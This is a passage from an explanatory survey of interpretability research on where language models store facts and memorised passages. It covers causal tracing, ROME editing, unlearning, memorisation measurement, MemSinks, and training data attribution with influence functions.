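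After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but its description of the physicist Robert Millikan did not shift to medicine. On average, the edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which the researchers took as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

But the edits work in only one direction. Changing how a model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits.

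An edited fact also seems to take a different route through the model from the original. Benz and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" and used the unembedding matrix to read the residual stream after each layer. A word associated with South Africa first entered the ten likeliest tokens at layer 39. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the likeliest token at layer 24. Because the new answer appears so much earlier, the edit looks more like an added shortcut that settles the answer before the old information arrives than a replacement of the old entry. This is only one example, but it is a reason not to treat a successful edit as proof that the engineer has found where the original fact is stored.

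### Does a trace predict where to edit?

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the results of tracing and editing also match for individual facts. For example, they asked whether editing layer 6 works better for a fact that tracing places there than for one it places in layer 18.

The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and then edited it separately at nine layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually change this model. The researchers scored each edit by dividing the increase in the new answer's probability by the largest increase possible. An edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99.

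At layer 6, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding trace strength raised this to 94.8 percent.

Those percentages need careful reading because ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from its poor results at the last layer, which leaves little for a trace to predict. But the high scores also cast doubt on the idea that an engineer has to edit a fact where it is stored. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and the trace never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent of the variation. The clearest relationship appeared when they trained the model to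 give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which closely imitates the tracing procedure and has little practical use.

Their explanation is that tracing measures where activations carry the information, while editing requires knowing where a change would alter the answer. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. They summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which is close to the conjecture Meng and colleagues made a year earlier.

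Hase and colleagues were surprised that a fact can be edited at many different layers, because one might expect later layers to depend on receiving information at the right depth. This is less surprising given a result from Shone and Dunlap, who moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If the output for "Seattle" keeps its meaning wherever it enters the residual stream, an edit that replaces "Seattle" with "Paris" can be made at many layers.

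Tracing therefore still has some value despite the objection. Hase and colleagues credit it with showing that the last token of the subject is important, and ROME does work better at that token than at others. They also tested only short English prompts on two fairly small models. Their result does undermine the practice of tracing a fact, editing the layer with the strongest trace and citing the edit's success as evidence that the fact was stored there.

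### Regions and single layers

Another difficulty is that the traced layer can change with the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced three sentences in GPT-2 XL that all lead to "Paris":

| Prompt | Traced layer |
| --- | --- |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

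For two prompts about the Space Needle, the trace pointed to layers 18 and 14. In both, "Seattle" was already among the ten most likely tokens by the second or third layer, apparently because the prompts contained the word "downtown", which the model associates with Seattle. When the researchers moved "downtown" earlier in the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared that early, though the trace still pointed to layer 14. So a model can reach the same answer partly through the landmark and partly through the other words, in proportions that depend on the phrasing.

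These are a handful of prompts chosen to demonstrate a piece of software, and Benz and colleagues say the variation needs proper study. They also found that the traces tended to fall in a similar region of the model. The fairest reading of the newer work also seems to be that tracing finds a stable region but can't reliably identify a fact's exact location within it.

The best evidence that different kinds of model store facts in the same region comes from Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next token, so they might have stored facts elsewhere. Park and Jo compared two of them with two ordinary language models of the same size and depth. In all four, tracing pointed to the MLPs in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject. The peaks were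 weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model recalled equally well. Editing worked over a broad range of layers. The best range overlapped with the traced one but did not match it, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly.

The region's location depends on the model and its training. *Moir* (2026) reports traces for three models, each before and after training to follow instructions. The strongest layer for facts came earliest in Llama 3.1, and the effect was most spread out in OLMo 2. In Qwen3-8B, instruction training moved the peak from layer 8 to layer 14. *Moir* also notes that the weights in these layers hold more than facts, since the same matrices are involved in abilities such as coding and mathematics.

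Researchers differ in how they choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still uses tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but also compares eight candidate ranges by editing the same 1,000 facts in each. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further work that supports Hase and colleagues, and proposes using gradients to choose the layer instead.

The best place to add a fact also depends on the method used. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught Llama-3.1-8B invented facts by training small additional matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. When they added matrices to only one part of the model, the late layers worked best and the early layers poorly, whereas ROME-style edits tend to work best in the early to middle layers. Adding matrices to every layer worked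 better still, and the model answered 89.6 percent of direct and paraphrased questions correctly. If the best place to change a fact were also where the model stores it, the two methods would imply different locations.

### Many neurons, mostly related to the fact

A layer is a coarse unit with thousands of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong, and they conclude that models recall facts through several paths.

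The neurons can still be interpreted. Shone and Dunlap judged each neuron by both what activates it and what it adds to the model's output, and found that most of the neurons involved in a fact represented something related to it. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. Their "John" neuron, for example, is involved in two unrelated facts but adds only the name each time.

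That result is encouraging for understanding how a model arrives at an answer, but it is less useful for deleting a fact, because a neuron that adds "John" is probably also used for other facts about people called John.

### Deletion as a test

Someone who has found where a model stores a fact should be able to remove it. Removal is a stricter test than editing, because an edit succeeds once the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, even if everything that supported the old answer is still in the weights.

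Where a model stores facts matters to developers because they may want to remove private or dangerous information from it, and retraining it without the relevant documents is very expensive. Researchers have therefore developed unlearning methods, which change a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never learned something. They usually measure success by how low the model scores on questions about the subject.

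Unlearning can make a model fail a question either by erasing the fact or by suppressing it. Suppose several neurons together add 5 to the score of the correct answer. Unlearning could reduce that contribution to zero, or it could leave the 5 in place and train other neurons to subtract 6, in which case the fact is still stored in the weights.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of a model with those of public versions that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They liken the mechanism behind unlearning that generalises to a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only for certain inputs.

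The finding covers one subject and a limited set of methods, so it doesn't prove that deletion is impossible. But it does mean that developers can't treat a model's failure to answer as proof that the information is gone. Hase and colleagues' experiments on erasing facts don't prove deletion either. They measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, and it could fall whether the fact was removed or only suppressed.

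Hiding a fact may still be enough for some purposes. A company that wants its chatbot to stop repeating an outdated address may not care what remains in the weights. But hiding is a poor solution for anyone who publishes the weights, because other people can then modify the model and may undo it.

### What "stored here" can mean

Much of the disagreement about where facts are kept comes from using "stored" for three different relations. The two neurons from the earlier example show how these relations differ. Each neuron adds 3 to the score of "Paris", while "Lyon" has a score of 2. Suppose one neuron is in layer 10 and the other in layer 20.

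Both neurons carry the fact. If noise disabled both, restoring either one would give "Paris" the higher score again, 3 to 2. Causal tracing is a test of this kind, so it would identify both as places where the fact is stored.

Editing layer 30 is enough to change the answer, even though that layer contributed nothing to the original one. An engineer could make a neuron there add 5 to the score for "Lyon" whenever the prompt is about the capital of France, and "Lyon" would win by 7 to 6. Reversing the edit would restore "Paris". So a successful edit would not show where the fact had been stored.

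Neither neuron on its own is **needed for** the answer, since "Paris" still wins with one of them missing. Only the pair is needed.

To delete a fact, an engineer has to find the whole set of parameters whose removal would erase it, for every phrasing and in both directions, and then show that the model doesn't need the same parameters for much else. There is good evidence that the middle MLPs carry information about a subject, and that changing one matrix is often enough to replace an answer. But in looking for the parameters a fact depends on, researchers have found large groups of neurons with recognisable meanings, most of which probably help with other facts too.

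## Where in the weights are memorised passages kept?

A memorised passage seems easier to find than a fact, which can be phrased in many ways. A page of a novel has one wording, so a researcher can check word for word whether the model still produces it. The researcher must first establish that the passage is in the weights at all, which takes more care than prompting a chatbot and reading the reply.

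### Measuring memorisation

The usual test splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix. The researcher gives the model the prefix, takes the likeliest token at every step, and counts the passage as memorised if the output matches the suffix exactly. This test can miss a passage that the model would reproduce in one attempt out of three. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculate the probability that the model continues the prefix with exactly the right 50 tokens:

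*p* = *p*(token 1) × *p*(token 2) × … × *p*(token 50)

Each factor is the probability of the correct token given the prefix and all the correct tokens before it. Running the model once over the passage gives all 50 factors, so there is no need to sample thousands of outputs.

The product of the token probabilities, *p*, is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 0.9, *p* would be only about 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if *p* is at least 0.1 percent, which requires a typical probability of about 0.87 per token. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, *p* was 35 percent in Llama 1 30B, so a user would need about three attempts on average to get it.

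The researchers slide a 100-token window through a whole book, ten characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 of these windows. Each window consists of a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one suffix whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

They applied this procedure to 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest by hand, including many famous titles. The training data of the three models below included Books3, but their coverage differs enormously:

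| Model | Book | *p* at least 1% | *p* at least 10% | *p* at least 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

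Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. In Llama 3.1 70B, about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3 passed the test for memorisation, yet the model had memorised nearly all of *1984*. An average over a training set is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular book a model has memorised.

The result also depends on the length of the prefix. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5 percent with prefixes of 50 tokens and nearly 80 percent with prefixes of 800. Some passages in other books could not be extracted with prefixes of any length tested. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a passage is absent from the weights, and the coverage figures are best read as minimums.

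A high score is much stronger evidence. As a control, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. Only four small areas of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates passed, and these held widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. The researchers also tested Llama models on novels published after the models' training ended. In one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage came within a factor of a trillion of the threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

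In the most extreme result, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of the first *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers gave it the six-token opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it write 50 tokens at a time, using a search that keeps the eight most probable continuations. Each step's output became the prompt for the next. The researchers intervened only to insert the next chapter heading when the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter. The opening was too short to contain the book, so the text must have come from the weights.

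### How much text can the weights hold?

*Harry Potter* is an exception, and a model could not memorise its whole training set this way. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated how much information a model's parameters can hold in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained small models on random tokens, which contain no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

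They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes it worth 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens worth 704. Suppose a trained model gives every correct token a probability of ¼. Someone with access to the model then needs only 2 bits per token to write the sequence down, or 128 in all, so the model must hold the other 576. Summed over the dataset:

memorised bits = bits in the data − bits still needed with the model's help

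As the researchers enlarged the dataset, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each parameter took up 16 bits on disk. Doubling that to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra space went unused.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model of that size, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity is therefore about 0.002 bits per training token.

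Real text takes fewer than 11 bits per token to store, because a model that has learned the language can already predict much of it. If the model's loss is 2 nats per token before it memorises anything, storing the text exactly takes about 2.9 more bits per token. The 28.8 billion bits would then hold about 10 billion tokens, or one in 1,500, if the model used none of its capacity for anything else.

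The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter is uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li derived from invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris's approach with random labels and a different set of small transformers, and got about 0.78 bits. These figures would reduce the share to about one token in 2,700 and one in 7,000, respectively. The conclusion holds whichever figure is right, because even if all 16 bits of every parameter held memorised text, there would be room for only about one token in 340.

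This limit applies to distinct text. A passage that occurs a thousand times in the corpus needs storing only once, so the share of the corpus that a model can recite may be higher.

However, a large model has ample capacity to memorise any particular book. At 2.9 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens would need about 290,000 bits, the capacity of some 80,000 parameters. Llama 3.1 70B has nearly a million times as many. Training need not pack each book into its own block of 80,000 parameters, where a search could find it. The same bits could just as well be spread thinly over billions of parameters that are also used for other things.

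### Planting a text and looking for it

Early findings were mixed. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues identified one attention head in the lower layers of GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, that was strongly associated with memorised paragraphs. Other researchers cite *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, for the opposite view, that memorisation is distributed across a model.

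A basic difficulty is that nobody knows the right answer, so there is nothing to check a search method against. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, got around this by hiding texts in known places. In their INJ test, short for injection, they took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data was older than that. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1 or 1 percent of the neurons across all layers and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model could recite the sentence. Then they asked five search methods to find the neurons, and scored each one by its recall:

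recall = planted neurons that the method named / all planted neurons

The best method, Hard Concrete, learns a switch for every neuron to search for the smallest set with which the model can still recite the text. When researchers planted a sentence in 0.1 percent of a model's neurons and used the method to select 0.5 percent, the selection included more than 80 percent of the planted neurons in three of four models.

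That is far better than chance, but the method could select five neurons for each planted one. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. If 307 of them held the sentence and the method selected 1,536, a recall of 80 percent would mean about 246 correct selections and 1,290 wrong ones.

A planted sentence may also be unusually easy to find, because the rest of the model had no part in learning it. Chang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, DEL, short for deletion, on passages that models had memorised in ordinary training. They switched off the neurons that each method named for one passage, then measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly. They did the same for other memorised passages, which a precise deletion should leave alone. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after they switched off 0.5 percent of the neurons:

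| How the neurons were chosen | GPT-2 XL: target passage | GPT-2 XL: other passages | Pythia 6.9B: target passage | Pythia 6.9B: other passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming, a similar method | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Largest activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| At random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

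All the methods found neurons that mattered much more for the target than for other passages. None of them erased the target completely, and those that erased the most usually did more damage elsewhere. The damage tended to affect related passages. Deleting one postal address hurt the model's recall of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another. Chang and colleagues point out that this could be a failure of the method, or that the model could use the same neurons for related passages.

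Switching off the same number of neurons in a single layer erased much less of the target than spreading the deletions over many layers. The one exception was an early layer, where the deletions damaged everything. The neurons that a passage needs therefore seem to be scattered across many layers, so the passage is unlikely to be found in a single matrix.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) extended the planting approach to individual weights and to models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They picked 1,200 fictional people at random from PANORAMA, an existing dataset of made-up phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the weights available for planting. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text, mixed in throughout,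 could change all the weights.

The researchers then ran current unlearning methods on these models. The methods did well at stopping the models from giving the details, but they targeted weights very imprecisely, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method restricted to the correct weights erased the information thoroughly and resisted the attacks much better.

This is good evidence that knowing the location would be useful. But it shows only which set of weights holds the data for a group of about 200 people, and in the larger model that set contains hundreds of millions of weights. The researchers also knew the location only because they had chosen it before training.

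### Recalled or guessed?

Some of the disagreement about location may come from counting different things as memorised. A model can correctly continue a list of the numbers from 1 to 100 even if it never saw that list in training. Morris and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary text. As they enlarged a carefully deduplicated training set, the rate at which models completed training passages word for word fell until it matched the rate for passages they had never seen. At that point, general skill at predicting text could account for all the successful completions.

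This means that a list of "extractable" passages can include many that the model could produce without storing them. It doesn't conflict with the results for *Harry Potter*, whose text probably occurs in many places on the web.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tried to separate passages that a model guesses from those it recalls. They used 64-token passages from the training data of the Pythia models whose last 32 tokens the model reproduces exactly when given the first 32. They classed a passage as guessed if it follows a repeating or incrementing pattern, or if its two halves share much of their wording. They classed the rest as recalled.

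In the published version by Dentan and colleagues, one guessed passage is computer code that draws arrows from R23 to Y3, then from R24 to Y4, and so on. It occurs only twice in the training data, but anyone could continue the pattern. A recalled passage, from an article about the Germanwings pilot, occurs 783 times.

To check whether the model treats guessed and recalled passages differently, the researchers trained small image-recognition networks on its attention patterns. The networks could distinguish guessed, recalled and non-memorised passages, scoring at least 89 out of 100 for each class. With an older classification, based partly on how often a passage occurs in the training data, the lowest class score was 65.

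The informative patterns for guessed passages were in the lower layers, where tokens attended to matching places earlier in the text, while those for recalled passages were near the top of the model, where each token attended mostly to the few before it. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54 percent of the passages in the GPT-Neo study were code. They suggest that the attention head in that study helps the model follow regular syntax, and that the finding is unlikely to hold for all memorised text.

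This seems a plausible explanation for at least part of the conflict, but the evidence is indirect. Attention patterns are activations, so they can show how a model uses information while it recites a passage, but not which parameters store that information. The study also ignored the MLPs. The researchers say that a significant proportion of extractable passages are guesses, which is a reason to distrust any search that doesn't remove them first.

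### Separating memorisation as a whole

Another strategy is to try to separate memorisation in general from everything else the model does, instead of looking for one passage. Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire did this using the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move from their current values in a given direction.

Suppose a model uses one direction in its weights for all of a thousand texts, and the curvature along that direction is 1 for each text, so the average is also 1. The model might use another direction for only one of those texts, a memorised passage, with a curvature of 50 for that passage and 0 for the other 999 texts. The average is then 0.05. Directions that are nearly flat on average are therefore good candidates for memorised text, and researchers can look for them without a list of memorised passages.

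Removing the flat directions also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts, so they seem to hold several kinds of specialised material. A developer also can't use the method to find which of them hold a particular page.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked instead at how memorisation develops during training. They used saved versions of the Pythia models from many stages of training and simulated what one more step on a given passage would do to each. The effect of an update on the loss for a passage is:

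change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly changes in the weights affect the loss on the passage. Alignment is 1 if the update moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss fastest, 0 if it moves them at right angles to that direction, and negative if it makes the passage harder to predict. With a sensitivity of 2 and an update of size 0.01, an alignment of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.006.

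The researchers compared memorised passages that occur more than five times in the training data, memorised passages that occur five times or fewer, and similar passages that the model had not memorised. In Pythia-1B, the memorised passages were already easier to predict than the unmemorised ones within the first 1 percent of training. Updates from a much-repeated passage had an alignment with that passage of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 0.18 for unmemorised passages.

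Updates from other texts tended to interfere with the frequently repeated passages, so the model kept forgetting and relearning them. These updates interfered much less with the rarer memorised passages, which may be why a few occurrences were enough for the model to memorise them.

Both the learning and the forgetting were strongest in the lower layers. This seems to contradict Dentan and colleagues, especially since Eichin and colleagues had excluded code and repetitive text, but the two groups measured different things. Training could store most of a passage in the lower layers even if the attention patterns that distinguish recitation appear higher up.

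Eichin and colleagues then set the weights with the greatest influence to zero. After they changed at most about 20,000 of the roughly one billion weights in Pythia-1B, the model reproduced almost none of the memorised passages in the sample, while its loss on the other passages rose by less than 0.1. In models with up to a billion parameters, they could get the same result by changing a single attention head.

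The experiment suggests that reciting any of the passages depends on that head, but it doesn't show that the passages are stored there. Unrelated passages failed together, and Eichin and colleagues describe a shared mechanism in a first-layer head, which forms early in training. Disrupting a shared mechanism would stop the model from reciting all the passages, wherever they were stored. The result is strong evidence about which parameters the model uses to recite, and it might lead to a practical fix, but it doesn't distinguish the parameters that store one passage from those that store another.

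The results of the memorisation test also didn't fully reproduce. When Eichin and colleagues repeated it, between 10 and 20 percent of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorised failed. Usually only a few tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. A probability such as the one Cooper and colleagues calculate should be less affected by these differences, because it wouldn't drop to zero when two tokens are nearly tied.

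### Can training put memorised text in a known place?

If memorised text is hard to find after training, developers could try to control where it is stored. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first showed why removing it later is difficult. They trained a model on 20,000 short children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In another version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Existing methods could remove the random strings with little harm to the model, but removing the natural stories did more damage or worked less well. A model can use its general knowledge of English to memorise a normal story, which makes the story hard to separate from that knowledge.

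They first tried to solve this by strictly separating the neurons in each MLP into two sets. The repeated stories could change only the memorisation neurons, and all other text could change only the general neurons. This failed in two ways. The model learned more slowly because its general neurons never learned from the repeated stories, and removing the memorisation neurons still made the model worse at predicting new text.

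A small example explains the second failure. Suppose the correct next word in an ordinary sentence needs a score of 5, and the memorisation neurons happen to add 2. The general neurons then learn to add only 3. Removing the memorisation neurons lowers the score to 3 and makes the prediction worse, even though training on ordinary text never changed those neurons.

Memorization Sinks, or MemSinks, avoids strict separation:

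1. **Divide the neurons.** In the main small experiment, 70 percent of each MLP's neurons are shared and active for every text. The other 30 percent form a pool of "sinks".
2. **Give every text an identifier.** The identifier determines which 30 percent of the sinks are active for that text. The rest are off.
3. **Train as usual.** Every text changes the shared neurons and its own sinks. When a text comes up again, the same sinks are active.
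4. **Remove the pool.** After training, the developer switches off all the sinks and uses only the shared neurons.

The method relies on forgetting. Between two repetitions of a story, training on thousands of other texts changes the shared neurons and partly overwrites the exact wording stored in them. General patterns survive because the other texts reinforce them. A given sink is off for 70 percent of other texts, so it keeps the wording for longer. When the story comes up again, the sinks already predict much of it, so the remaining error does less to make the shared neurons memorise it. The shared neurons also can't come to depend on any one sink, because each sink is usually off.

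In the small experiment, an ordinary model reached almost zero loss on the repeated stories. In a model trained with MemSinks, removing the pool raised the loss on those stories to about two thirds of what a model that had not memorised them would have. Its predictions on new stories were about as good as an ordinary model's, and better than those of a model that never saw the repeated stories.

Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with some repeated stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models still predicted new stories better than, or about as well as, models that had seen each story only once. This is an advantage over the usual remedy of deleting duplicates, which loses the benefit of repetition. But up to half of the gap remained,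 so the shared neurons probably still held some of the wording. The researchers haven't tested whether a determined attacker could extract it.

The method has drawbacks. The developer trains neurons that are later discarded, and the loss of quality grows as models get smaller. Every copy of a text needs the same identifier. MemSinks still worked when 10 percent of the repetitions had a wrong one, but worked less well at 50 percent. This could be a serious problem on the web, where pieces of a famous novel turn up in reviews, essays and collections of quotations. The larger test used only 2 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the Llama 3 model in the capacity example. The developer has to set up the method before training, so it can't be applied to a model that already exists.

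Even where it works, MemSinks sets aside a place for memorised text in general rather than for each passage, because there are far fewer sinks than texts and the texts have to share them. If each story's sinks are chosen at random, two stories share about 30 percent of their sinks. A developer could look up one story's sinks, but deleting them would also remove about 30 percent of every other story's sinks.

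## Can an output be traced to the training documents behind it?

Even if nobody can find where a model stores a fact, someone with the training data can ask which documents the fact came from. Suppose a model answers that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. A text search can find the pages in its training data that mention this, and there may be hundreds. Training data attribution is the harder task of estimating how the model's answer would change if it had never trained on a particular page.

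### Searching the training text

OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that also appear verbatim in a model's answer. Within seconds, it shows the user these passages and the documents that contain them. It can do this because the institute publishes its models' training data.

Exact matching misses a document that gives the same information in other words. BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, only requires documents to share some words with the query. In the version that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare with newer methods, each word of the query adds the following to the score of a document of average length:

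rarity of the word × 2.5*f* / (*f* + 1.5)

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document. One occurrence adds the word's rarity to the document's score, and five add about 1.9 times that amount. A document that mentions both "Curie" and "Warsaw" therefore tends to rank above one that repeats a common word such as "born".

Neither OLMoTrace nor BM25 uses the model's weights. OLMoTrace would find the same documents if a person had typed the answer, and BM25 would return the same list for a model trained on none of the documents on it.

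In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) added copies of problems from a mathematics benchmark to a small model's training data, then tested whether various methods could find the copy of each problem. AirRep, which uses a separate network to compare texts, found the copy for 89.8 percent of the problems that the model had memorised and 94.2 percent of those it hadn't. AirRep's finding a copy was therefore no evidence that training on it had affected the model.

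### Leaving one document out

Attribution usually starts from the leave-one-out effect. For a training document *z* and a query *q*, which consists of a prompt and the answer to be explained, it is:

effect = loss on *q* after retraining without *z* − loss on *q* with the original model

If the effect is positive, the document made the answer more likely. Because retraining for every document is unaffordable, researchers estimate the effect with influence functions, which come from statistics in the 1970s and which Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017. The influence score is:

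influence of *z* on *q* = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

The calculation runs from right to left:

- ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the document. Training on the document pushed the parameters in the opposite direction, so without it they would end up further along this gradient.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other documents hold the parameters firmly in place. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, therefore shrinks the expected movement in those directions and enlarges it in flat ones.
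- ∇L(*q*) is the gradient of the loss on the query. Its dot product with the expected movement estimates how much that loss would change.

Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

The whole calculation is easy to follow in a model with a single parameter, θ, that predicts a number *y* with a loss of ½(θ − *y*)². If the training values are 1, 3 and 5, the best θ is their average, 3. For a query value of 4, the loss is 0.5. Without the 5, θ would be 2 and the query loss would be 2, so the true effect of removing the 5 is an increase of 1.5.

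The gradient of this loss is θ − *y*, which is −1 for the query and −2 for the training value 5. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so the influence score is 2. Dividing by the number of training values, three, gives 0.67, less than half the true effect. The estimate is too low because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in the weight of one example, whereas removing the 5 removes a third of the data. With a hundred copies of each value, removing a single 5 would raise the query loss by 0.00671, and the formula gives 0.00667.

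This source of error therefore matters less for a single document in a huge collection. Repeated documents cause a different problem, even when the effect of removing one is measured exactly. If the training data contains a second 5, θ is 3.5 and the query loss is 0.125. Removing one of the 5s now raises the loss by only 0.375, because the other remains. Removing both raises it by 1.875, five times as much.

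If a thousand pages give Marie Curie's birthplace, the leave-one-out effect of each page may be close to zero, even though together the pages taught the model the fact. Removing one neuron at a time has the same problem when several neurons support an answer.

### Making the calculation affordable

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tests models as small as 125 million parameters. Even at that size, the Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries, so practical methods never build it.

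Gradient similarity compares the gradients of a query and a training document directly, without accounting for the curvature of the training loss. Leaving out the curvature can change the ranking of documents. Suppose a query's gradient is (1, 1), and the training loss has a curvature of 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. One document has the gradient (2, 0) and another has (0, 0.5). Gradient similarity gives them scores of 2 and 0.5. Dividing by the curvature in each direction changes the scores to 0.2 and 5, so the second document ranks first.

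K-FAC approximates the curvature separately for each weight matrix and ignores interactions between matrices. It builds each approximation from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, this replaces 5.6 trillion entries with about 10 million. EK-FAC adds a correction that requires another pass through the training data.

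TRAK and TrackStar compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers using a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. They then estimate the curvature from the compressed gradients. TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same magnitude so that documents with unusually large gradients don't dominate the results.

Tracing outputs with gradients still takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues scored 5,000 short documents for 200 queries on a model with 4 billion parameters, using one A100 graphics processor. Computing EK-FAC and two kinds of gradient similarity took 39 hours. TrackStar and three related methods together took 6.6 hours, and TRAK took 2.7. BM25 takes only seconds on an ordinary processor. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of documents, so the 39-hour job would take almost 900 years for a billion documents.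 Researchers can also save compressed gradients and reuse them for new queries.

Researchers often score only a sample of the training data, which may leave out the document that most influenced the output. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, drew 5 million sentences from a collection of 146 million.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters and read the documents with the highest influence scores. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the scores seemed to follow surface features of the text more than its meaning, although larger models showed more abstract connections. Reading the top documents can suggest such patterns, but it can't establish that the documents caused the output.

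### Assumptions that neural networks break

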